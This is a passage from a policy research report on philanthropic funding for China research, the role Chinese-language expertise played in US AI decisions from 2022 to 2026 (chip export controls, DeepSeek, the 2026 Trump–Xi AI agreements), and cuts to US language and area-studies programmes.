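Larger donors came later. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* says that ChinaTalk now has five full-time staff and has received money from Emergent Ventures, Macroscopic and Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. It describes Manifund's grants as ChinaTalk's first outside funding. Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?* counts ChinaTalk's early reporting on DeepSeek among the results of those grants. Manifund gave this account in 2026 while raising money for its own programme, and the order of events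 doesn't prove that the first grant led to the others. Becker, ChinaTalk's first outside backer, was not a China specialist and had judged the podcast's quality by listening to it for a long time.

When ChinaTalk asked for money again at the end of 2025, Schneider wrote that funding was "still holding us back". By then his complaint was mostly about the form of grants. Funders expect long reports and small events, so podcasts and shorter research often get no direct support. ChinaTalk accepts only unrestricted funding, which it can spend on any of its work, and Schneider acknowledges that this policy has limited how many people he can hire. He has also had grants arrive nine months late, a long wait for an organisation without savings.

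In 2025, a new group in Singapore called AI Governance Exchange made a smaller appeal on Manifund. It wanted to connect Chinese and Western work on AI safety. Its founders were Jeffery Wang, who had done policy research at ByteDance in Beijing, and Sarah Sun, a former machine-learning engineer. They were living on their savings and asked for $5,000 to set up and run a legal entity, which they needed before they could apply for many other grants. Another $7,000 to $15,000 would have paid for a month of work in Singapore, where a large AI conference was about to bring Chinese and American researchers together.

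The two founders said that AI governance organisations had an "URGENT and CRITICAL need for China expertise". They said that in advising several of these organisations, they had found people holding important discussions with China without a basic understanding of the country. This is the most direct recent statement of the shortage, but the founders' income depended on others believing it. They named the organisations they had advised, and those they said could vouch for them, only in private. A grantmaker with good contacts in China could have checked the founders' reputation in an afternoon, but one without such contacts had to rely mostly on the founders' own account.

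### Other reasons to give little

A funder who understands China well may still doubt that research on it changes anything. Stephen Clare, who has studied the risk of war between great powers, replied to the 2022 post that the median think tank paper plausibly has about zero impact and that the average effect might be negligible too. He wanted to know how many careful projects fail for each one that succeeds, which a philanthropist needs to know to compare China research with other causes, such as vaccines.

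Schneider and Prasad had offered only what they called hunches: an 80 to 90 percent chance that Western funding for research can influence policy towards China, a 75 to 90 percent chance that more money would improve the research, and a 40 to 60 percent chance that better policy could materially reduce catastrophic risk. If all three have to hold, the combined chance is between 24 and 49 percent. Clare was asking how large the reduction would be and what it would cost, which these estimates don't cover. Schneider and Prasad also cited a study that found a return of $220 for every dollar spent on lobbying. But companies lobby for tax breaks that they can count in dollars, so the figure is little help in estimating the return on research meant to prevent a war.

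The longtime CIA analyst who had read the 2022 estimate was more sceptical than Clare that better understanding would reduce the risk of war. The analyst didn't think that poor understanding contributed much to the risk, because material interests, ideology and organisations' self-interest drive most decisions, but still considered better public research "a good and very cheap thing", worth funding with money from the defence budget. The case is therefore easier to make to a government that already spends heavily on China than to a philanthropist choosing among all the world's problems.

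By 2025, Schneider himself had doubts. He told Garg that a better understanding of China might have improved many decisions by 5 or 10 percent during the Biden years. After Washington changed how it treated allies, science and immigration, he thought understanding China had become "a sideshow" and preferred to argue directly for alliances, science and immigration. A donor who heard the interview could reasonably have decided to fund something else.

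In the invented example, Clare's doubt lowers the value of a good grant. If a good grant were worth half a unit instead of 2, the reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time would approve grants worth −0.2 each on average, so the funder should still give nothing. From outside, a funder who can't recognise good China research looks the same as one who thinks even good research achieves little, but hiring a China adviser would change only the first funder's decisions.

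Becker settled on political risk as the explanation, and the best evidence for it also comes from Australia. Pooley and Laurenceson (2023), in *Australian government support for research collaboration with the PRC*, studied projects with partners in China rather than projects about China. The research council's main scheme funded between 50 and 80 of these in earlier years but 23 in the 2022 round, after public allegations that such partnerships helped Chinese spies. Pooley and Laurenceson warn that researchers avoid Chinese partners to protect their chances of a grant. American funders have similar reasons to be careful, though research that uses only published documents carries much less risk than a joint laboratory. If politics is the main obstacle, better knowledge of China might help funders distinguish between these kinds of work but wouldn't protect them from a hostile congressional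 hearing.

Other funders may worry about making the rivalry worse. People who commented on a draft of the 2022 post asked whether more research on China would speed up competition and raise the risk of war. Schneider and Prasad answered that good analysis reduces hype as often as it adds to it, and gave CSET's study of Chinese AI spending as an example. The example is fair, but they overstated the error it corrected. They wrote that the figure in circulation was 100 times too high, when it was about 8 to 35 times CSET's estimate. The post also proposed lobbying for better weapons procurement to deter Beijing. The CIA analyst raised a harder objection to this proposal, which was that a stronger military might make Washington more willing to fight.

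This worry hasn't stopped every funder. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* reported in 2023 that some of the new AI policy groups wanted tighter limits on chip exports to China. It also reported that Open Philanthropy gave $2.7 million for AI governance work at Rethink Priorities, the parent of one new institute.

The loss of FTX's money explains less of the shortage of funding for China research than its timing suggests. Schneider and Prasad named FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruist causes, and Open Philanthropy as possible funders. FTX went bankrupt a few months later, in November 2022, which removed a likely donor just as ChinaTalk was preparing to look for one. But the field was already short of money before the bankruptcy, and when AI safety funding later recovered, funding for China research did not rise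 with it. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving awarded $36.6 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, according to The Next Web. That is nearly a thousand times what ChinaTalk raised on Manifund, though Redwood does technical work on a far larger scale.

Habit may matter as much as any of these factors. Garg said a foundation can spend two and a half years planning a programme, then recruit someone to move across the country and run it. Dropping the programme a year later looks chaotic, so foundations keep programmes they would no longer choose, which Garg calls "portfolio regret". Schneider had looked into whether Ford might support ChinaTalk and found broad mission statements that were hard to connect with ChinaTalk's work. Ford has other goals, but it can hardly lack people who know China, because it has funded China studies since the 1950s.

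Schneider and Garg sketched an alternative in which a fund starts from a result, such as ten important books on US–China relations by 2029. They assumed that one author in five would succeed and wanted to be 75 percent sure of reaching ten. The fund would then have to back nearly 60 authors, since 50 would give it only slightly better than even odds. Few foundations set targets like this, perhaps because doing so makes failure visible.

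Some think tanks wouldn't spend the money on training. An anonymous reviewer who had worked in Washington think tanks for nearly ten years told Schneider that corporate money rarely reaches junior staff, because managers prefer to spend it on senior scholars and research trips. Some senior scholars, the reviewer said, would resist even a large grant tied to junior posts, because supervising people takes time. The reviewer praised CNAS and CSET for developing young staff and said Brookings had deep problems doing so. These are one person's impressions, but they suggest that a funder has to choose the institution carefully as well as the subject. The reviewer also doubted that donors would support several centres like CSET at once, since think tanks survive by finding a niche and donors tend to want the best one.

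### Money for AI

In September 2025, James Palmer made nearly the opposite complaint to ChinaTalk's, arguing in Foreign Policy's *Why China Hawks Love Talking About AI* that AI was drawing too much of Washington's attention away from other competition with China, especially in clean energy and biotechnology. Palmer suggested that one reason was the AI money flowing through the city, as cryptocurrency money had before it. The Trump administration had cut so many federal grants that think tanks and analysts needed any support they could get.

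Palmer offered this as a possibility, without figures, and gave more weight to politics, because AI was one of the few scientific fields the White House wasn't attacking. Palmer also treats AI as overhyped in the column, but the point about money doesn't depend on that. If an analyst of Chinese batteries loses a federal grant and finds that donors are paying for work on AI, the analyst has a good reason to change subjects.

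Donors can fund many papers about an AI race with China without paying anyone to learn Chinese. A technology analyst can write such a paper in a few months from English sources, which suits a one-year grant. So spending on "China and AI" could rise without increasing the number of people who can read the standards behind a Chinese AI rule. The rise could even reduce expertise on the rest of China's economy.

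By 2026 AI safety had more money than its grantmakers could easily place. Manifund says that Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far was $160 million and that people in the field expect much more from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. It worries about finding enough good projects and enough people to judge them, because contacts, location and expertise limit what any grantmaker sees. It therefore gives budgets to many part-time grantmakers, called regrantors, and its 2025 guidance for choosing them listed China among the places it wanted to cover, alongside London, Washington and the San Francisco Bay Area. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million that year. Two regrantors who know Chinese AI and have $100,000 each could together have funded ChinaTalk's whole 2023 request.

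## US decisions that rested on beliefs about Chinese AI, 2022 to 2026

People who want more money for research on Chinese AI assume that the research can improve what the government does. For that to happen, officials have to come across the research and make decisions that depend on their beliefs about China. Surveys show fairly well what officials read. It is harder to establish whether their reading changes their decisions, and the best evidence comes from looking closely at particular decisions.

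### What officials read

*2011 Policymaker Survey* (Avey and Desch 2013) asked people who had held senior national security posts under the three presidents from George H. W. Bush to George W. Bush what information mattered in their jobs. Of the 915 people Avey and Desch tried to reach, 234 completed the survey. Among the roughly 200 who answered this question, 66 percent rated classified reports "very important" and 64 percent rated newspapers the same, a difference too small to be meaningful. Avey and Desch's 2014 article on the survey is the usual source for the claim that officials find newspapers about as useful as classified reports.

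TRIP, a research project at the College of William & Mary that had helped with the first survey, asked 625 current and former officials a similar question in the winter of 2017–18 (TRIP 2018).

| Source rated "very important" | 2011 survey | 2017 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Classified reports | 66% | 70% |
| Newspapers | 64% | 63% (with magazines) |
| Think tank reports | Not asked | 42% |
| Professional or policy journals | 24% | 36% |
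| Academic work | 18% | 19% (articles), 7% (books) |
| Blogs | 22% (with news sites) | 11% |

Officials may rank newspapers highly for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, since they need to know what reporters will ask the president about. But officials gave similar answers when the government asked them. *Surveying Intelligence Consumers*, a once-confidential article released by the CIA, reports that readers of intelligence in the 1980s found newspapers and academic research about as useful as the agencies' own products.

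Think tanks reach officials more easily than universities do. In the 2017 survey, 56 percent of officials called lack of time a very significant obstacle to using academic work, and 45 percent said the same of its abstraction. But officials valued knowledge of particular places. In 2011, 69 percent called area studies very useful to policymakers, about twice the share for political science, though only 3 percent had trained in the field.

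In an experiment, TRIP also told officials that 52, 74 or 93 percent of international relations experts had concluded that a policy would benefit the United States, and asked whether this would make them more likely to support it. The shares who said yes were 27, 56 and 77 percent, respectively. But the policy was unnamed and had no opponents, so it was easy to be open-minded about it. A third of the officials in the survey also said it was very important to seek out academic research as outside support for a policy, which often means looking for research after the decision has been made.

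The most recent survey, reported in *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report* (Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues, 2023), did not include the earlier question about classified reports. Officials could name up to three main sources of news about the world. They named internet news sites most often (48 percent), while 36 percent named people they knew through work and 7 percent named podcasts. Only 8 percent of those contacted replied.

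Former intelligence officers told Schneider that secret intelligence clearly improves forecasts for the next one to three months, but that its advantage fades quickly beyond three to six months. The longtime CIA analyst who commented on Schneider and Prasad's 2022 estimate of the field explained that spies can steal secrets, which somebody in Beijing knows, but not mysteries, such as what Xi Jinping will do in a crisis five years from now, which even Xi doesn't know. The agencies sometimes have little information even on secrets. Bloomberg reported in November 2021 that Biden administration officials were frustrated by the lack of good intelligence on Xi's inner circle.

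Most decisions about AI look years ahead, and the most important actors are companies. Alex Rubin, who had spent ten years at the CIA working on China and emerging technology, said in a 2025 ChinaTalk podcast interview, *America's R&D Reckoning*, that much of the useful information on commercial technology is industry rumours and what firms hear from customers. Chinese companies also publicise their progress to attract investors and staff. Schneider, the host, guessed that 90 to 95 percent of the strategically important information about Chinese commercial technology is public, and that the proportions are roughly reversed for the military. He was answering funders who had asked why they should pay for work that the intelligence agencies presumably did already, so he had a reason to guess high. Rubin agreed with the general point but gave no percentage.

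### The October 2022 chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The department said it wanted to keep this technology out of Chinese weapons programmes and mass surveillance. The policy depended on the beliefs that Chinese companies needed American chips to train leading AI models and that they could not soon replace those chips with Chinese ones.

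The belief that China depended on foreign technology was sound, and anyone who read Chinese could have checked it. In 2018 *Science and Technology Daily*, a newspaper run by China's science ministry, published 35 articles on technologies that China could not make, including advanced chips and the lithography machines that print them. CSET summarised the series in English in May 2022, five months before the controls. Later evidence also supports the belief. In January 2025 the Chinese investment firm Shixiang held a private meeting of dozens of AI researchers and investors. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues translated a summary of the meeting in *DeepSeek* (2025). The participants thought that no company had enough computing power, and that a laboratory exploring new methods needs far more of it than one following others.

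Any estimate of how quickly China would replace American chips was a forecast, and people still disagree about it. Some participants in the Shixiang meeting observed that fields the United States has closed to China tend to become highly competitive once China breaks through. Restrictions had also pushed Chinese laboratories towards cheaper methods. A China specialist in 2022 could have predicted both reactions but not their size, which depended on engineering that nobody had done yet.

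Transformer names another belief behind the controls, that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would gain irreversible dominance. But the article says this idea became popular among officials after the release of ChatGPT, which came nearly two months after the controls. The belief therefore better explains why the Biden administration kept tightening the controls than why it introduced them. The policy also did not depend on this belief, since a government commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had already recommended stricter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021. The article also says the 2022 controls covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, but the government first issued controls on those in January 2025.

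Better knowledge of China would probably not have stopped the controls, and some China expertise went into designing them. The clearest flaw in the 2022 rules had little to do with China, and an engineer was more likely to foresee it than a China specialist. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed the H800, a slightly weaker chip that fell just within the limits, and sold it to Chinese firms until the US government closed the gap a year later.

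### The call for an AI "Manhattan Project"

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI before anyone else. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI.

Transformer considers the belief that China is racing to build AGI a misreading. The "AI Plus" policy of 2025, China's most detailed national plan for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and is mainly about using AI throughout the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for AGI. The government has made no concerted attempt to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state AGI project would need. China's economic planning agency compares AI to electricity and the steam engine, neither of which was a race that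 a country won by finishing first.

But the commission could not have read documents from 2025 and 2026, and the evidence available to it was more mixed. In the ChinaTalk interview, Rubin noted that a 2024 Chinese plan for "future industries" listed AGI among the technologies to support, alongside humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The standard Chinese translation of AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much more modest goal. Someone who searched Chinese documents for the phrase would find a good deal of official interest and could easily mistake it for a race to build AGI.

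Some Chinese companies want to build AGI in the American sense, as the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said. But they had much less money for it than American companies. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing combined, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world.

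The commission treated an ambition shared by several companies, and a line in government plans, as a national race. That overstated the evidence, though public documents could not have settled whether there was a race, because a Chinese project might be secret, as the original Manhattan Project was. Such a project would be harder to hide now, because it would need so many chips and so much electricity that other Chinese firms would notice the loss.

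Officials can test such claims when they want to. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, one intelligence official later concluded that Sam Altman's 2017 claim about a Chinese AGI project "was just being used as a sales pitch". Supporters of the 2024 recommendation also had commercial interests. Helberg was advising the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large defence contracts. A better understanding of Chinese plans might have embarrassed the commission, but it is unlikely to have changed the vote of anyone who wanted the programme for other reasons. Congress is not known to have funded such a programme, so the belief affected what people in Washington said more than what the government did.

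### DeepSeek, January 2025

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A week later American technology shares fell sharply, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Investors and officials had believed that Chinese laboratories were well behind and that only huge spending could produce a leading model. Participants in the Shixiang meeting put the gap at three to nine months, while outsiders had assumed two years.

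The information was public. The Chinese business site 36Kr interviewed DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in May 2023, when his hedge fund announced that it was building language models, and again in 2024. ChinaTalk published an English translation of the second interview in November 2024. Liang said in it that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. In December DeepSeek published a technical report in English about R1's base model. The report gave the number of chips used and a cost of about $5.6 million for the final training run, and stated that this figure excluded earlier research. Many American commentators then compared it with the entire budgets of American laboratories.

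Reading Chinese would have given an analyst only a modest head start in learning about DeepSeek. Schneider and colleagues write that people in China's own AI community "rarely mentioned" the company before December 2024. That is probably a slight overstatement, since the low price of an earlier DeepSeek model had set off a price war among Chinese AI companies in May 2024. Still, Chinese journalists were also asking in January 2025 who was behind DeepSeek. Ding and Huang, who both read Chinese, had overestimated the American lead too.

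Specialists could still correct the errors that followed. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI said that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced chips. The Shixiang participants called this "definitely not reality" and estimated from public information that it had 10,000 older chips and perhaps 3,000 H800s. They had not seen DeepSeek's accounts, and people in the Chinese industry had reason to deny that it had got around the American rules. But their summary made a point that the market had missed. A company following others might need only a tenth of the computing power the pioneers had used, so one cheap model did not show that the next advance would be cheap.

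The panic seems to have changed arguments more than decisions. Critics of the chip controls said DeepSeek proved the controls had failed, while supporters said it showed the need for tighter ones. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said R1 proved President Trump right to cancel the Biden administration's order on AI safety. But Trump had promised to cancel the order during his election campaign, and did so on the day R1 came out, before Washington had noticed the model.

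### Whether China takes AI risk seriously

Sacks also complained that the Biden order had restrained American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". Many opponents of AI regulation make this argument. When California considered a bill in 2024 that would have required safety testing of the most powerful models, a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". People who make this argument assume that the Chinese government does not regulate its own companies.

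China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which include security assessments, were in force while the United States had no comparable national law. In September 2025 the Chinese standards committee TC260 published a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists loss of human control among the dangers and makes preventing it a guiding principle. The framework is guidance, so companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

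A sceptic can still doubt that China is preparing for the worst risks, because most of the binding rules are about political content, personal data and fraud. A regulator can censor a chatbot strictly and do little to find out whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. The belief is therefore wrong about regulation in general but partly untested on catastrophic risk. To test that part, outsiders would need to know what Chinese companies test for and what they do with the results.

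The best evidence on that narrower question comes from meetings between experts. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize-winning student essay by Yaqi Li, describes two main series. Brookings and Tsinghua University have held 12 rounds of talks on AI and national security since 2019 and produced a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions side by side. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023, bring together leading computer scientists. Participants agreed in Beijing in March 2024 on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, took part in a July 2025 meeting in Shanghai on AI that deceives people.

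Scientists can sign a statement without their government agreeing to anything, and Western participants sometimes can't tell whether a Chinese colleague is giving a personal view or an official one. A network of Chinese AI safety institutions launched in February 2025 includes two research bodies with direct government ties. Li points out that such ties also give these researchers influence at home. Their presence at such meetings is fair evidence that the Chinese state tolerates serious discussion of AI safety, but weaker evidence of how far it would go to restrain a Chinese company that was catching up with an American one.

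Almost all of this was available in English, including the scientists' joint statements, so a shortage of translators can't explain why the belief survived. Li blames a split between two professional groups that seldom mix. The researchers who meet Chinese scientists depend on private foundations interested in safety, while the think tanks that brief Congress depend on government contracts and donors close to the defence industry. For example, there is no procedure for passing the definitions in the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary to the American agency that sets technical standards. The essay overstates the split, since Brookings also briefs Congress and CSET belongs to both groups, but it does suggest that more research would not have been enough without people to bring it to government.

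Knowing the facts would probably not have changed many minds either. Companies that opposed the California bill had commercial reasons to do so, whatever the Chinese government did. When the governor vetoed it, his main objection was that it covered only the largest models.

### What the 2026 summits did

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI was on the agenda each time. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US had not yet made a similar announcement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In June, the Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation, according to Tian's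 *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*.

The second summit, in Washington in September, had more definite results. The governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs overall. They also established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake.

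Before the third summit, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reported that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to protect the American lead. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its limits on chip sales to China. At the meeting, the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but it is unclear what these require of either country. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that, at the regional summit held in the city at the same time, Trump opposed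 global rules on AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

These agreements have made outdated Li's prediction, published earlier in the year, that an official framework might not emerge under this administration. They also make it harder to argue that Washington's beliefs about China ruled out cooperation. Shortly before the May summit, Transformer quoted Bessent as writing that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Six months later, he described plans to exchange testing methods with Beijing.

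New AI systems probably did more to bring this about than new research on China. In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank that supported the talks, pointed out that the latest American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would soon be able to do the same. Treasury Secretary Bessent had already warned that AI could be used to attack American banks, a concern that does not require knowledge of Chinese.

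Specialists matter more now that there is something to negotiate. The two governments have agreed to discuss "superintelligence", but Trump did not say what the word means when he described his conversation with Xi in Shenzhen. Small differences in wording can also hide larger disagreements. After the May summit, both sides said they wanted a constructive relationship of "strategic stability". Seth (2026) noted in the *South China Morning Post* that the White House added "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity" and Beijing left that out. China watchers then argued over what the Chinese phrase revealed about Beijing's aims. An incident channel will raise the same difficulty, because the people using it will have to agree quickly on what counts as an incident.

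### Do interests matter more than knowledge?

The longtime CIA analyst thought that interests and ideology, more than poor understanding, drive the most important parts of American policy towards China and the risk of war. The analyst argued that officials' ideological commitments come from emotion and that facts rarely change them. This objection deserves particular weight because the analyst spent a career providing officials with facts.

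Chip policy since 2022 fits the objection well. The Biden administration and officials in the second Trump administration both said that the United States was in a race with China, but the former concluded that it had to keep its chips away from Chinese firms and the latter that it had to get the whole world to use American technology. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Both administrations had access to the same analysts. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a chip with reduced performance, to China. It allowed the sales again in July, days after Nvidia's chief executive had met the president. Nothing learned about China in those three months explains the change.

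Schneider and Prasad tried to show that knowledge matters with three examples from history. They argued that Britain, France and the United States could have stopped Hitler earlier if they had understood his aims. They also argued that better knowledge of Japanese politics might have led Washington to design sanctions that did not provoke the attack on Pearl Harbor, and that the United States might have avoided the Vietnam War if it had recognised that Ho Chi Minh was above all a nationalist who distrusted China.

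These examples are weaker than they look, because in each case the government had people who understood the danger. Britain's ambassador in Berlin, Horace Rumbold, warned London in 1933 to take Hitler's writings seriously. Joseph Grew, the US ambassador in Tokyo, wrote a month before Pearl Harbor that war might come with dramatic suddenness. Some of the American officers who met Ho in 1945 reported that he was a nationalist who wanted American support. Leaders had the information but gave more weight to something else, as the CIA analyst would expect, although more experts might have been harder to ignore.

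The objection is less convincing for the details of a policy than for its direction. An official might support export controls out of dislike for the Chinese government, but someone still has to know which machines China is unable to make. If the government gets that wrong, American companies lose sales for nothing. Expertise probably also matters more when a subject is new and officials have not yet taken sides, as was true of AI until a few years ago. The TRIP experiment is consistent with this, since officials said they would follow the experts on a policy that had no history.

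The four cases give limited support to the claim that ignorance about China has led to worse decisions on AI. The chip controls drew on good information. The commission's Manhattan Project proposal and the belief that China ignores AI risk both went well beyond the evidence, but the people who repeated these claims often had other reasons for the policies they wanted. DeepSeek surprised specialists as well. The most plausible harm from ignorance is lost time. American and Chinese scientists had agreed on red lines more than two years before their governments agreed to warn each other of an accident. But a better-informed administration might have waited just as long, for fear of looking weak.

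### Could more research make the rivalry worse?

If knowledge does affect decisions, the effect could be harmful. A government can use research on an opponent's weaknesses to decide where to apply pressure, and research on its strengths can frighten officials into spending more. Fear can also spread from one country to the other. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks of New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out, and a Chinese participant there said the opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who has studied the idea of an AI race, warns that the idea could become self-fulfilling in this way.

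Schneider and Prasad replied that good analysis reduces hype as often as it adds to it. This fits what Yuen Yuen Ang, then a political scientist at the University of Michigan, told Congress in 2022. Ang said that Chinese leaders have grand strategies but are often unsure how to carry them out, and that they sometimes overreach and then retreat. Americans who study only the strategies will think China is more capable than it is. Ang thought that speeches and directives, most of them public, were enough to correct this mistake if analysts were trained to interpret them.

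The four cases suggest that accurate information about China weakens the case for hawkish policies about as often as it strengthens it. Accurate information would have weakened the arguments for an AI Manhattan Project and against domestic safety rules, which were said only to help Beijing. But accurate information about China's dependence on foreign machines made export controls look more attractive. The facts about DeepSeek supported both sides, because the company had fewer chips than some Americans claimed but was much closer to the leading American laboratories than almost anyone had thought.

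A funder therefore can't assume that research on China will calm the rivalry, because the effect depends partly on which questions it funds. A programme that studies only Chinese chokepoints and military contracts will mostly produce reasons to compete, even if every paper is accurate. One that also studies how Chinese regulators handle dangerous models would give American negotiators information they could use when the new dialogue meets. Governments will keep making decisions about Chinese AI either way, and without public research they will rely more on newspapers and on companies with products to sell.

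## Cuts to study, language training and government analysis, 2020 to 2026

The federal government stopped paying for most kinds of study in mainland China in 2020. In 2025 it also withdrew the money that helped American universities teach foreign languages and area studies. The 2025 cuts affected specialists on every part of the world, not only China.

| Date | What stopped | Reach of the cut | Later position |
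|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Peace Corps in China | China only | Still closed in 2026 |
| 2020 | Boren Awards, Critical Language Scholarship and National Security Language Initiative for Youth in mainland China | Awards continue for other places | Still suspended for the mainland in September 2026 |
| July 2020 | Fulbright exchanges | China and Hong Kong only | Still suspended in September 2026 |
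| 2025 | $85.7 million for Title VI and Fulbright-Hays | All regions and languages | Congress voted new money for 2026, and the White House asked for most of it back |

### The programmes that closed in 2020

President Trump ended Fulbright exchanges with China and Hong Kong by an executive order of 14 July 2020. The order covered both Chinese scholars coming to the United States and Americans going the other way. Trump issued it in response to Beijing's new national security law for Hong Kong, and it also cut many other ties. However, Levine and Doshi, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, attribute the suspension partly to the risk that China might detain participants.

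The Peace Corps, which had sent volunteers to teach English in Chinese towns since 1993, announced in January 2020 that it would leave China. It made that decision before the pandemic reached the United States, although USCET lists the programme among those that closed during the pandemic.

The pandemic stopped the language awards. The State Department runs the Critical Language Scholarship for university students and the National Security Language Initiative for Youth for teenagers, and both programs now send their Mandarin students to Taiwan. The Defense Department funds the Boren Awards, which recipients can't use in mainland China.

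AmCham China, the American chamber of commerce in Beijing, said in its 2024 report *Bridging Borders* that these programmes were unlikely to return while the State Department advised Americans to reconsider travel to China. The department softened that advice the month the report came out, after China released three imprisoned Americans. The programmes stayed shut, so the travel warning cannot have been the only obstacle.

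These awards probably never funded more than a few hundred people a year, so their loss explains little of the overall fall in student numbers. But they paid for intensive language study and long stays, which most student trips did not include. Chinese government scholarships are the obvious alternative, but USCET found that many American students were reluctant to take them.

### The money for teaching at home

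In March 2025 the Education Department laid off the staff of the office that ran its Title VI and Fulbright-Hays programmes. Title VI covers university centres and Foreign Language and Area Studies (FLAS) fellowships. Fulbright-Hays, which is separate from the State Department's Fulbright exchanges, pays for research and training abroad.

It then spent the programmes' 2025 budget on other things. Members of Congress put the sum at $85,664,000 in a letter published by the office of Rep. Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. They wrote that this had cancelled roughly 350 Title VI grants and, with them, more than 1,500 FLAS fellowships. The signatories were asking for the money to be restored in 2027, so they had a reason to stress the damage.

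Universities could ask the department to reconsider, but it had also told them that the money was already gone, according to *NewsNet March 2026* (2026), the newsletter of ASEEES, the association for Slavic and East European studies. A contributor wondered whether the appeals were "entirely performative". The two main programmes, which funded centres and fellowships, accounted for about $60 million and 124 grants. Specialists on Russia, Africa and the Middle East lost this money along with China specialists.

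Congress kept funding Title VI and Fulbright-Hays, although the administration had wanted to give them nothing. The Joint National Committee for Languages (JNCL), a lobby group, reported in January 2026 that negotiators had cut the programmes by $5 million, which would leave about $81 million. The spending bill became Public Law 119–75, which the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* uses as the baseline for 2027.

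The White House budget office then asked Congress to cancel $810 million it had approved for 2026. About $70 million of that was for Title VI, according to JNCL's *White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to rescind $810 million*. Title VI had about $75 million before the $5 million cut, so if that whole cut fell on Title VI, the White House was asking Congress to cancel almost all of the program's remaining money.

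JNCL warned that applicants might receive no awards. It also wrote that many members of Congress and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, believed the move was illegal. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president may hold back money for 45 days while Congress considers a request to cancel it. The office has long objected to requests made so late that the money expires before Congress acts. Levine and Doshi still described the whole system as "gutted" on 23 September 2026, a week before the fiscal year ended.

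Defence funding for languages did better. JNCL reported that the Defense Department's World Language Advancement and Readiness Grants survived with a 50 percent increase. However, these grants go to schools, and a pupil who starts Mandarin at 14 needs about ten more years to become able to analyse Communist Party documents professionally. Universities will have less federal support for teaching those pupils later, unless Congress prevails on Title VI.

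The Defense Department has also used its language funding to remove Chinese influence from campuses. A 2018 law barred it from funding Chinese teaching at universities that hosted a Confucius Institute. AmCham China counts more than 100 of these institutes in 2019 and fewer than five by 2024. Within about six years, American universities lost the Chinese government's support for teaching Chinese, along with much of the US government's support.

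### How many Americans still go

Open Doors, the annual survey of American universities, has the longest run of student numbers. The figures in its column below come from *Country and Area Facts and Figures 2025 China* (2026). Nicholas Burns, the American ambassador in Beijing until January 2025, gave separate figures for the last three years.

| Academic year | Open Doors | Ambassador Burns |
|---|---|---|
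| 2018–19 | 11,639 | |
| 2019–20 | 2,481 | |
| 2020–21 | 382 | |
| 2021–22 | 211 | |
| 2022–23 | 469 | 350 |
| 2023–24 | 1,749 | About 800 |
| 2024–25 | Not in the November 2026 announcement | 1,104 |

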